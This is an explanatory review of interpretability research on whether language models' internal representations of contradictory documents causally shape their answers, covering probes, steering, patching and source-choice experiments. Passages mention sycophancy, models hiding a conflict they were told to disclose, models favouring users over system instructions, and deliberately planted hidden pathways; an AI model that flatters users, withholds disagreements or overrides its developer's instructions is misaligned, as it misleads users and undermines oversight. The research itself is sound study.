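# Do Internal Representations of Contradiction Shape a Language Model's Final Decision?

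## What would it mean for an internal contradiction to shape an answer?

Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have to answer from contradictory information. Researchers can examine a model while it runs to look for internal states that track the contradiction, but such a state could accompany the answer without helping to produce it.

Suppose a user supplies a model with two documents about a bridge and asks when the bridge opened. One document gives 1931 and the other 1934. The model answers 1934 and does not mention the other date.

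Several different internal processes could produce that same reply. The model might have copied the date nearest to the question without comparing it with the other. It might have represented the contradiction internally but chosen 1934 for an unrelated reason, such as the order of the documents. The contradiction might have influenced the choice, for instance by triggering a comparison of the two sources. Or the model might have been about to mention both dates before a learned preference for short, confident answers led it to give only one.

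A model registers a conflict when it has an internal state that differs depending on whether the information is incompatible. This state is a *conflict signal*. Holding both dates is not enough, since a model could do so without marking them as incompatible. *Source choice* is which document the answer follows, and *disclosure* is telling the user that the documents disagree. A model can do either, both or neither of these last two. For example, "1934, though one document gives 1931" does both, while "the documents disagree" only discloses.

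Assefa and Cho (2026) draw this distinction in *Hidden Commitment* and give a real example similar to the bridge. One document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and another to 1989, and the model was told to describe any disagreement before answering. It answered 1989 without mentioning the disagreement. In the small Qwen model they studied, the state that best predicted disclosure appeared just before the response began, whereas source choice was clearest later, as the model wrote out the answer, so the three-way split is not a sequence of stages.

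### Inside the model

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Assefa and Cho's Qwen model has 24 layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions, so a head can bring the date of an earlier document forward to the end of the question. *MLP blocks* (short for multi-layer perceptron) transform the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, also credits MLP blocks with much of the retrieval of facts learned in training.

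All these components communicate through the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads of that layer have made their addition. Since each component adds to the stream, information that an early layer writes there tends to persist until some later component cancels it. Leftovers are therefore normal.

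After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, so the difference between two logits determines the odds between two tokens. If the logit for the token that completes "1934" is 2 higher than the logit for the token that completes "1931", the model gives the first token $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability of the second. Experimenters like this measure because it can change well before the written answer does. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, use it for grammar, comparing the logits of "is" and "are" after "The nurse" and "The nurses".

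### Reading and changing internal states

To look for a conflict signal, an experimenter runs the model on many inputs, some with conflicting documents and some with consistent ones, and records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict from the recorded vectors whether the documents conflict. Most probes are linear, meaning they base the prediction on a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

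A *mean-difference direction* needs less machinery still. The experimenter averages the vectors in each group and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} h_i,$$

with $A$ the conflicting inputs and $B$ the consistent ones. The dot product of a new vector with $v$ then gives a score, which is high when the input resembles group $A$.

Researchers usually evaluate such a score by its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three conflicting inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two consistent inputs score 0.5 and 0.2. The conflicting input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one conflicting and one consistent input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

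Probes and mean differences find only what the experimenter has labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) works without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the residual stream as a sum of directions from a large dictionary,

$$h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

under a penalty that keeps most of the $z_j$ at zero. Each entry $j$ is an SAE *latent*. Someone still has to work out what a latent stands for, usually from the texts on which it is active, so a label such as "contradiction" is an interpretation and may be wrong.

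All of this is reading. The simplest way to write is *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

With the raw mean difference and $\alpha = 1$, this edit moves the average consistent state exactly onto the average conflicting one. Experimenters often use much larger edits. Che and Li describe earlier work in which the added vector was roughly twice as long as the state it modified. An edit that large can push a feature far outside its *natural range*, the values it has on ordinary, unedited inputs. Assefa and Cho scale their direction by the typical size of an entry in the current state, so a strength of 3 in their paper isn't comparable to a strength of 3 elsewhere.

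*Ablation* removes something and observes what changes in the output. An experimenter can set a component's output to zero, or subtract the part of the state that lies along a direction:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

*Patching* replaces a state in one run with the state from another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that a particular location in the network holds the sum of the first two. The network outputs 6 on the input (1, 2, 3). The experimenter then runs it on (4, 5, 6), saves the state at that location, and inserts it into the first run. If the location holds the partial sum and the network uses it, the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output stays at 6, the hypothesis is wrong. In the bridge example, one could insert a state from a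 run where both documents say 1934 into the run where they disagree, and see whether the date or the disclosure changes.

### Kinds of contradiction

Researchers use "conflict" for several situations, and a signal found in one may not exist in another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes the standard taxonomy, which has three kinds of knowledge conflict: conflict among the supplied texts, conflict between a text and what the model learned in training, and conflict within what the model learned.

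Resolving a conflict among texts can mean different things, even within a single benchmark. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 5,781 such conflicts, sorted into six types, some of which are hardly contradictions. Two documents may describe different people who share a name, or two diagnoses may both be right because one names a syndrome and the other the specific pathogen. In those cases a model scores well by giving an even-handed summary, whereas with planted misinformation it must pick the one correct answer.

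When a document conflicts with a model's memory, an answer can be faithful to the document without being factually correct, or the reverse. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office when the user asks who holds it now. Repeating that name is faithful to the passage, while the newer name may be correct but isn't supported by it. If the user had asked who held the office according to the document, the name in the passage would be the right answer. An experiment that makes a model answer from the document instead of memory therefore changes which source the model uses, but whether that is an improvement depends on the task.

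In a conflict within memory, the contradictory answers both come from the model's weights, and the prompt contains no disagreement. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They wrote biographies of fictional people, gave 1,000 of them a second biography that differed in one fact, such as the university attended, and continued training language models on the whole set. A question about the university then calls up two answers.

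That taxonomy leaves out two kinds. One is contradiction between statements in an argument. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, ask models whether "Alice is married to Bob" entails or contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The task here is to recognise the contradiction, unlike in the bridge example, where the conflict makes it harder to give a date.

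The other is a mismatch between the model's output and the correct result, as when a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) separates knowledge conflicts from hallucinations, which are outputs that depart from the facts or from the input. This separation makes sense because the output contains only one side of the mismatch. The mismatch is an *internal* contradiction only if the model also computes or stores the correct answer, 102.

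### Why uncertainty and error come into it

People study conflict and uncertainty together mainly because conflict tends to make models less certain. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, the spread of the model's probabilities over the next token. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 0.69 (in natural units) when two tokens share it equally. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports average entropy in a Qwen model as it worked out a rule from examples in its prompt. Entropy rose from 0.0952 to 0.1161 when some of the examples contradicted the rule. Despite this average increase, entropy alone would be a poor guide to whether a given prompt contained a conflict, because the gap is only about one standard deviation (just over 0.02 in both conditions).

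Pham and colleagues tracked entropy through the layers of GPT-2 XL, an older open model. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final matrix to intermediate states to see what the model would output if it stopped there. They compared a version trained on the contradictory biographies with one trained on a consistent set. Entropy fell similarly in both until layer 40, near the end of the network, then kept falling towards zero in the consistent model and rose in the other. They interpret this to mean that the model settles on an answer early and the rival fact comes into play only in the last layers. That is probably too strong, because intermediate layers organise information differently from the final one, as Barez and colleagues note, so the lens may miss a rival fact that is already present in another form.

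Still, uncertainty has many causes other than conflict. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) treats conflicting evidence as one of four forms of uncertainty, along with ambiguity, missing information and general doubt with no particular cause. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates conflict from ignorance in models that process both images and text. It finds that hallucinations are associated with conflict, and failures on unfamiliar kinds of input with ignorance. "Conflict" here means a clash between internal features that support and oppose a prediction, which is looser than a clash between two sources. Conflict also doesn't always make the answer uncertain. A model that always follows the later document could register the clash over the bridge and still put nearly all its probability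 on 1934.

Error differs from both internal conflict and uncertainty because it depends on the world. If the bridge opened in 1931, the answer 1934 is wrong whether or not the model represented a conflict and however confident it was. A model can, however, have an internal state that correlates with being wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares probes for such states with output signals, including entropy, the probability of the top token, and the margin between the top two.

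Because of this overlap, a "conflict direction" computed as the mean difference between the model's activations on conflicting and consistent inputs may represent general doubt. To rule that out, an experimenter needs inputs that make the model unsure without contradicting each other.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the model answers. In the bridge example, the conflicting prompts contain two dates and the consistent prompts contain one, so a probe that only detected a second date would score perfectly. Yang and colleagues found that linear probes separate conflicting from consistent inputs with an AUROC above 0.85 for most of their conflict types. The signal for temporal conflicts appeared earliest in the network, which they attributed to explicit markers in the text. Yuan and Vlachos point out that their models got nearly every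 contradiction wrong and nearly every entailment right, so a probe trained to tell successes from failures might only be detecting the label the model was about to output.

The probe may also learn the task itself rather than detect something the model already represents. Earlier researchers tested this with control tasks, in which they gave words arbitrary labels and trained probes to predict them. The probes often did well, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) recounts, because the internal states identify individual words and a probe can memorize each word's label.

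Even if a probe reads exactly the right property, it doesn't show that the network uses that property to produce its answer. For example, a network could have a unit that copies an input perfectly but whose outgoing connections all have weight zero. A probe on that unit would score 1, but deleting the unit wouldn't change the output. Geiger and colleagues make the same argument formally with a small network. This can also happen in a transformer, because later layers may not use information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

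Yang and colleagues found that models given conflicting documents carried a readable conflict signal, yet their answers tended to follow whichever piece of evidence came first. We would expect this pattern if the signal played no part in source choice. The pattern doesn't prove that, since the signal might affect the answer in some other way, and we would need an intervention to find out.

Probes are still useful for detection. Someone who wants a warning that an answer rests on disputed evidence needs a reliable correlate, and Barez and colleagues defend probes on those grounds. It is a mistake, though, to treat a high AUROC as evidence that a model *used* what the probe read. A subtler mistake is to find a probe direction that does affect behaviour and assume that the SAE latents closest to it carry the effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests that assumption.

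### Two questions

To test whether an internal contradiction shapes an answer, researchers can change the signal that represents it and see whether the answer changes. Each test needs to specify the outcome and the kind of claim it supports. An edit that switches the date from 1934 to 1931 may not affect whether the model discloses the contradiction, and neither result shows whether the model would decline to answer. Che and Li distinguish four kinds of claim: association, control, sufficiency and use. Even a dramatic steering result establishes only control.

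A model may represent information that it does not use. If a probe identifies conflicts far more reliably than the model's answers acknowledge them, there is a *knowledge-action gap*. Part of this gap may arise because the probe was trained on labelled examples that the model never had, so the size of the gap alone cannot show how much usable information the model left unused.

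## How can one test whether a model uses an internal signal?

Each of the four claims that Che and Li distinguish needs its own evidence. Applied to disclosure in the bridge example, they look like this:

| Claim | Meaning in the bridge example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The state differs between conflicting and consistent documents | The difference holds on new inputs, with the layer and labels fixed in advance |
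| Control | Pushing the state changes whether the model discloses | A steering effect, together with the value reached and the natural range |
| Sufficiency | Giving the state its usual "conflict" value makes the model report a conflict | The share of the natural difference in behaviour that this edit reproduces |
| Use | The model's own disclosure depends on the state | The share of the difference lost on removal, or regained on restoring the state after an upstream edit |

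Sufficiency and use concern the model's ordinary computation, so Che and Li test them only with values that the feature takes on real inputs. Neither claim implies the other. If three components carry the same warning about a conflict, installing the warning in one might be enough to trigger disclosure, but deleting it from one may not prevent disclosure because the other two still carry it. If the model needs the warning in all three at once, deleting it from one prevents disclosure, but installing it in only one doesn't trigger disclosure. Che and Li found both asymmetries in their study of how models represent whether they know an entity.

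### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li's clearest positive case is grammatical agreement, the choice between "is" and "are" after "The nurse" or "The nurses". They used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and their candidate feature was a set of 147 SAE latents at six points in the residual stream. Earlier researchers had linked these latents to agreement, but used test sentences with the same nouns as their training sentences. Che and Li wrote new test sentences, 232 singular-plural pairs in all.

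The behaviour $Y$ is the logit of the singular verb minus the logit of the plural verb. It averages 4.104 after singular nouns and −3.215 after plural nouns. The difference of about 7.32 is the *natural contrast*, $\Delta$. The plural input is $c_0$ and the singular input is $c_1$, and their natural feature values are $Z_0$ and $Z_1$. The average behaviour on input $c_i$ when the feature has the value $Z_j$ is $\bar Y_{ij}$, so unedited runs give $\bar Y_{00}$ and $\bar Y_{11}$.

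*Installation* starts with a run on "The nurse", in which the experimenter records the values of the 147 latents. The experimenter then runs the model on "The nurses" and overwrites its latents with the recorded values as the computation reaches each of the six points. The *sufficiency strength* is the share of the natural contrast that this reproduces:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\bar Y_{01} - \bar Y_{00}}{\Delta} = \frac{3.712 - (-3.215)}{7.319} = 0.946.$$

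The model now prefers the singular verb after a plural noun, by nearly the margin it would show after a singular one.

*Removal* copies the plural values into the singular run:

$$\rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\bar Y_{11} - \bar Y_{10}}{\Delta} = \frac{4.104 - (-2.855)}{7.319} = 0.951.$$

*Downstream rescue* takes two edits. The first damages the behaviour at an early point. Here it changed 60 latents in the embedding, where tokens first become vectors, and cut the singular preference from 4.104 to 2.893. The second edit leaves that damage in place and restores the 147 later latents to their natural values, which brought the preference back up to 3.955. With $\bar Y_U$ the average behaviour after the upstream edit and $\bar Y_{U+R}$ the average after the restoration,

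$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\bar Y_{U+R} - \bar Y_U}{\bar Y_{11} - \bar Y_U} = \frac{3.955 - 2.893}{4.104 - 2.893} = 0.877.$$

The denominator is the loss caused by the upstream edit, only 1.21 logits, or about a sixth of the natural contrast. The result therefore means only that the latents mediated most of this small loss.

Che and Li define *use strength* as the larger of the removal and rescue fractions, which is 0.951 here. They take the larger because the removal test can miss a feature when others are redundant with it, and the rescue test can miss one that works only jointly with others. The 95% intervals are fairly tight (0.92 to 0.97 for installation, 0.91 to 0.98 for removal, 0.81 to 0.93 for rescue). These results are good evidence that the model uses these latents for agreement. They also show that the tests can return high values, which makes low values elsewhere more meaningful.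 But the model is tiny, the task is simple and the feature is a set of 147 latents, so a single conflict direction in a large model could score much lower.

### The rule for writing a value

"Set the feature to this value" is not yet a complete instruction. An SAE has an encoder, which reads latent values $z_j$ off the residual stream, and a decoder, which assigns each latent a direction $d_j$. The obvious rule adds the requested change along those directions:

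$$\tilde h = h + \sum_j (z_j^* - z_j)\, d_j.$$

Because the latents overlap, encoding $\tilde h$ does not return exactly the requested values $z_j^*$. Che and Li therefore tried a second rule, which searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the encoder return almost exactly those values.

| Test | Writing along decoder directions | Matching the encoder's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 0.946 | 0.799 |
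| Removal | 0.951 | 0.981 |
| Rescue | 0.877 | 0.560 |

The second rule is far more accurate about the latents but clearly worse at reproducing the behaviour in two of the three tests. Later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output, and the two rules change the stream differently. Counting correct verbs would have missed the difference in behaviour, since installation gave the right verb on 229 of the 232 pairs under the first rule and 230 under the second. The average error in the logit difference, however, was 0.60 under the first rule and 1.48 under the second.

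So sufficiency and use strength depend on both the feature and the rule used to write it. A low rescue fraction under one rule is weak evidence against a feature if nobody has tried another.

### Erasing a property altogether

An older way to test whether a model uses a property is to delete the property instead of swapping its value. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method in *Amnesic Probing*, using BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe to detect a property, such as part of speech, in BERT's internal state, then projected out the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none did better than guessing the most common class. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited state.

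Erasing information about coarse parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so most of the loss came from the information in the erased directions. A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%. The final prediction step apparently doesn't depend on it, although earlier layers may already have used it.

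Erasure can damage more than the signal it targets. Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 directions, which lowered accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that with the original erasure method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of three cases. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, avoided this problem.

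Erasure estimates what the model would do with no information about the property, a condition that may never occur naturally, whereas Che and Li's removal estimates what the model would do if the information were different.

### Random directions as a control

Any large enough edit disturbs a network. Amnesic probing controls for this with random removals, and steering studies usually do so by repeating the edit with a random vector of the same length. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a direction that separates English from Chinese in a small Qwen model and added it at layer 18 while the model responded to English prompts. Chinese characters made up 99.4% of the output, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of equal length. The difference was smaller in the late layers of a small Llama model, where random vectors also caused some drift into the other language.

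Che and Li's agreement latents pass a similar check. Editing them moved the logit difference by almost 7, while editing random sets of latents, matched for number and for how often they are active, moved it by 0.28 to 0.65. The real edit was about twice as large as the random ones, which cannot account for a tenfold difference in effect.

Equal length is a loose match, though, because some directions disrupt a model much more than others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead scaled every vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Steering Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, shifted the paper's logit measure by 4.23 on average. None of 320 random directions shifted it that much, but one in twenty shifted it by more than 2.35, over half the steering effect.

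Beating random directions is also an easy test to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the steering direction. Luo and colleagues added a harder control, in which they rebuilt the mean difference after randomly flipping which member of each training pair counted as positive. Four of these 320 directions beat the real one, enough for steering to fail the threshold they had set in advance. But all four largely aligned with the real direction (cosine similarity above 0.8), so they were closer to noisy copies than to independent alternatives. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three similar controls, including shuffled labels and matched disruption, and found average effects near zero for all of them, compared with a gain of 0.124 from steering. Shuffled labels are apparently a harder control in some settings than in others.

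Showing that a candidate direction has a larger effect than random directions only rules out generic disturbance. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for SAE latents that respond to bad grammar. Ablating the candidates made ungrammatical sentences more probable, usually by more than ablating random latents did, but it often changed the probability of grammatical sentences too. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences rose by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23. Those latents affect how the model scores sentences in general, so it would be a mistake to call them error detectors. An experimenter who ablates a supposed conflict signal should likewise check what happens when the documents agree.

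### Unnatural states and dormant pathways

Steering often pushes a feature well outside its natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. At such values, the model may perform computations that it never performs on real inputs. Che and Li found possible evidence of this with a latent related to uncertainty, which clearly changed answers only when they pushed it beyond every value they had observed.

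Using natural values reduces the problem but does not remove it, because natural values can still be combined in unnatural ways. Suppose a model's ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1, and an experimenter takes the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from the state (0, 1). Both states are ordinary, but the patched state (1, 1) lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it does not affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs do not.

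*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) presents a minimal network in which the pernicious kind occurs. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

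Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 3, along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, changes the hidden state from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), so the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Copying the third number would have given the same output, but this patch leaves the third number unchanged. It instead uses the variation in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to change the dormant second number, which does.

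They found the same pattern in GPT-2, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. They trained a direction inside one MLP block so that patching along it would shift the model from "Mary" towards "John". This patch reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%. Yet patching the block's entire activation, which includes the direction, increased the difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to this illusion.

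Researchers disagree about how often interventions succeed through pathways that are normally inactive. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off revealed which interventions had depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, when directions were trained with easily detectable pathways present, 81–100% of their successes ran mainly through those pathways. Measuring how far a patched state was from natural states did not help identify these cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found almost no successes of this kind (at most 0.8%), but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% of the successes were suspect in one deliberately demanding test. Their check can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its own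 normal range, so the low figures do not rule out the problem. It seems most serious for directions trained to change the answer.

### Directions fitted on the output

A direction fitted on the model's output will tend to change that output almost by construction. An invented example shows how.

Suppose the state just before a model answers consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the documents conflict and 0 if they agree, and no later part of the network uses it. The second is the logit for opening with "The documents disagree" minus the logit for opening with a date. An experimenter gathers prompts with conflicting documents and sorts them by whether the model disclosed the conflict. Runs with disclosure average (1, 2), perhaps because those prompts asked for detail, and runs without it average (1, −2). The difference between the means is (0, 4).

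Adding this vector to a silent run changes (1, −2) to (1, 2), and the model discloses. The vector's entry for conflict is zero, and its only nonzero entry is the score for the reply itself, so the experimenter is wrong to call it a conflict direction.

The direction would easily beat random ones. Installation and removal between silent and disclosing runs would both return 1, at natural values. These results would correctly show that the model uses the second number, but it would be a mistake to label the direction as conflict between the documents. The mistake shows up when the output is held fixed. Among runs that open with a date, conflicting documents give (1, −2) and consistent ones give (0, −2), but the direction scores both at −8. A direction fitted on whether the documents conflict would be (1, 0), and adding it would not change the output.

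In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a case where steering followed the answer letter rather than its meaning. They asked models whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C), and built steering directions from one judgement towards another. With the original letters, steering raised the target judgement's margin by 4.63. They then reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, but kept the same directions. Steering still favoured the letter that had originally stood for the target judgement, by 3.00, while the margin for the target judgement itself fell by 0.33. A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length, in the part of the space that most affects the letter logits, accounted for 96.3% of this effect. On a different set of moral judgements, steering mostly followed the meaning. A steering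 score measured in a single answer format therefore doesn't show whether steering favours a judgement or only the letter assigned to it.

The problem is worse when the direction is trained on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why in *Whose Effect Is It?*, using another two-number state. Changing the input moves the state by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two numbers, so copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching along the unit direction (0.924, 0.383) instead adds (0.854, 0.354), which raises the output by about 1.21. The extra comes from the second number, which the input never changed. Training that rewards larger effects will find such directions.

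In a movie-review task with a small Qwen model, a trained direction at the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying that entire state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the natural effect instead of maximising it, most of the excess disappeared across their experiments. Copying the whole state is therefore a useful baseline, because it involves no training. By that measure, even the residual-stream result from GPT-2 calls for some caution, since the trained direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the full state.

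### What a convincing test reports

Someone who claims that a model uses an internal signal should report:

- which behaviour changed (source choice, disclosure, abstention or correctness) and how large the natural contrast was
- which labels produced the direction, and whether it still tracks the property when the output is held fixed or the answer format changes
- the layer, the tokens and the rule for writing values, with the values reached set against the natural range
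- the installation fraction, and the removal or rescue fraction, with intervals
- the effect of random edits that disrupt the model equally, and of copying the whole state at the same place
- what the edit does to inputs that it should leave alone.

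## When two documents disagree, what decides which one the model follows and whether it says so?

Both the order of two documents and the labels on them affect which one a model follows. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) measured the two effects separately in Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model. Each prompt contained two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", in answer to the same question. Fitch ran every pair of words in four arrangements, with each word in both positions and under both labels, to cancel out any built-in preference for one word. The model leaned towards the first text in all ten versions of the prompt. Moving a word from second place to first multiplied its odds by between 1.4 and 5.9, depending on the surrounding wording. When one text was framed as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update, that framing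 had about four times as much influence as the order. This ratio is only a rough guide because it comes from 13 word pairs and one model.

Yang and colleagues, whose models also favoured the earliest evidence, tried to correct this by changing the model's internal states. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on each document alone, averaged the resulting states, and computed the direction from the state for all the documents together to that average. Steering along this direction raised accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7% on conflicts about time, and from 24.8% to 37.0% on conflicts that require multi-step inference. However, a different vector, which makes the model rely more on the supplied text but does not correct for order, achieved more than three quarters of each gain, reaching 34.7% and 34.2%. Neither vector was the conflict signal that their probes had read, so the experiment does not show whether that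 signal affects the answer.

### A direction for the chosen source

Assefa and Cho looked for this choice inside the model, using FaithEval, a benchmark that includes questions with two incompatible documents. For instance, one document dates Irish independence to 1922 and the other to 1985. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that also uses the benchmark, explains that a model should report the conflict on these questions instead of picking a side. A one-sided answer is a failure even if it is true.

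Assefa and Cho ran Qwen 0.8B on 500 such questions, with the documents in both orders, and noted which document's answer appeared in each response. They then averaged the residual stream over the answer tokens and subtracted the mean for Document 1 answers from the mean for Document 2 answers to get a direction. They fit this direction with only 235 responses, and at layer 13 it separated the two kinds of answer on new questions with an AUROC of 0.994.

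In the benchmark's original order, Document 1 always has the true answer, so the direction could have been tracking truth. Swapping the documents rules this out, because the sign depended on which document the model answered from, whether or not that answer was true. The AUROC was 0.993 in the original order and 0.997 after the swap.

They also looked for the parts of the network that write to this direction. An MLP block contains many units called *neurons*. Neuron $j$ adds a fixed vector $w_j$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation $z_j$. Assefa and Cho first measured how much each neuron contributed to its block's output:

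$$\frac{|z_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert \sum_k z_k w_k\rVert}.$$

A classifier restricted to a small number of these scores selected about 156 neurons, mostly in layers 11 to 14, and predicted the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.900. Each neuron $j$ moved the state along the source-choice direction $\hat v$ by $z_j\,(w_j \cdot \hat v)$. Summing these movements over the selected neurons before layer 13 gave an AUROC of 0.934. Random sets of neurons from the same layers averaged 0.536, although two of the 100 sets did as well as the selected one. In Gemma 3 1B, a model from another family, 56 neurons gave 0.974, compared with 0.546 for random sets.

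Some of this alignment is expected, because Assefa and Cho used the same label, the chosen document, to identify both the neurons and the direction. In a causal test, subtracting or rescaling the sparse signal left the model's behaviour close to baseline, so they treat the neurons as a way to locate the signal rather than as a target for editing. Other components may carry enough of the same information to compensate for the change. The evidence shows that these neurons write to the direction, but not that the model's choice depends on them.

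The direction's timing raises a further doubt, because it can be read clearly only at the answer tokens. Probes at the end of the prompt and the start of the response did much worse. By the time the model is writing "1985", its state could simply record where that date came from. Assefa and Cho used the logit lens to check the timing on 30 questions. A preference between the first tokens of the two answers appeared at a median layer of 4.5, while the neuron signal appeared at layer 11. They conclude that the signal reflects a commitment that follows an earlier preference. The logit lens is unreliable in such early layers, so the figure of 4.5 may be inaccurate, but the order is consistent with the weak probe results at earlier tokens.

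### Steering the choice

If the direction only recorded which document the answer came from, steering with it would not change the answer. Assefa and Cho tested this by adding the direction at the end of the prompt and around the start of the answer, on 100 new questions with the documents in both orders. Without steering, the model followed Document 2 in 51.5% of the 200 runs. Among answers that matched one document, the share following Document 2 was 74.7% at a strength of +3 and 32.2% at −3. With a random direction perpendicular to the real one, the share stayed between 51.0% and 52.3%.

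Almost all the changes went in the intended direction. At a strength of +3, 41 answers moved from Document 1 to Document 2 and one moved the other way. At −3, 35 moved from Document 2 to Document 1 and one moved the other way. The edit was also fairly small. Its length relative to the state is the strength divided by the square root of the number of entries in the state. A model this size typically has about a thousand entries in its state, so a strength of 3 adds a vector roughly a tenth as long as the state.

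The problem with directions fitted on outputs applies only partly to this result. Assefa and Cho fitted the direction on which answer the model gave, but the answers were dates, names and other strings that differed from question to question. A fixed vector can't favour "1985" on one question and a person's name on the next just by raising the logit of a particular word. Later layers must be combining it with information about which answer belongs to which document.

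Still, the steering changed only 41 of the 97 answers that had followed Document 1 and 35 of the 103 that had followed Document 2. Either other influences on the choice are often stronger, or the edit came too late or was too small. In Che and Li's terms, the experiment establishes control, but not sufficiency or use.

In Gemma, steering changed the chosen source in 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction. All but one of the 28 changes went the intended way. Assefa and Cho fairly call this low-rate causal support, but the low rate doesn't show that Gemma relies on its direction less than Qwen does. They steered Gemma at a strength of 0.05, so if the scale means the same thing in both models, the edit was one-sixtieth the size of the one in Qwen. It still changed the wording of 83 responses, compared with 39 for the random direction, so some of its effect was unrelated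 to the choice of source.

A direction that accurately predicts a model's choice may also be poor for steering it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts in which the system's instructions, usually written by a developer, contradict the user's. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system's instructions in only 10% of these conflicts. Its internal states predicted the outcome with 97% balanced accuracy, 17 points higher than facts about the prompt alone. Steering with the average of four directions, each fitted on a different conflict, raised compliance with the system's instructions from 13.2% to 53.0%. Directions chosen mainly for separating outcomes across all the conflicts steered poorly. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch when a document contradicts a model's memory.

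### Commitment to a side or recognition of a conflict

The source-choice direction represents commitment to one document and probably carries little information about whether the documents contradict each other. Every prompt used to fit it contained a contradiction, so subtracting one group's mean from the other's would cancel out a conflict signal, unless that signal was stronger in one group. Steering along the direction therefore tests whether commitment affects the answer, while leaving any conflict signal roughly unchanged.

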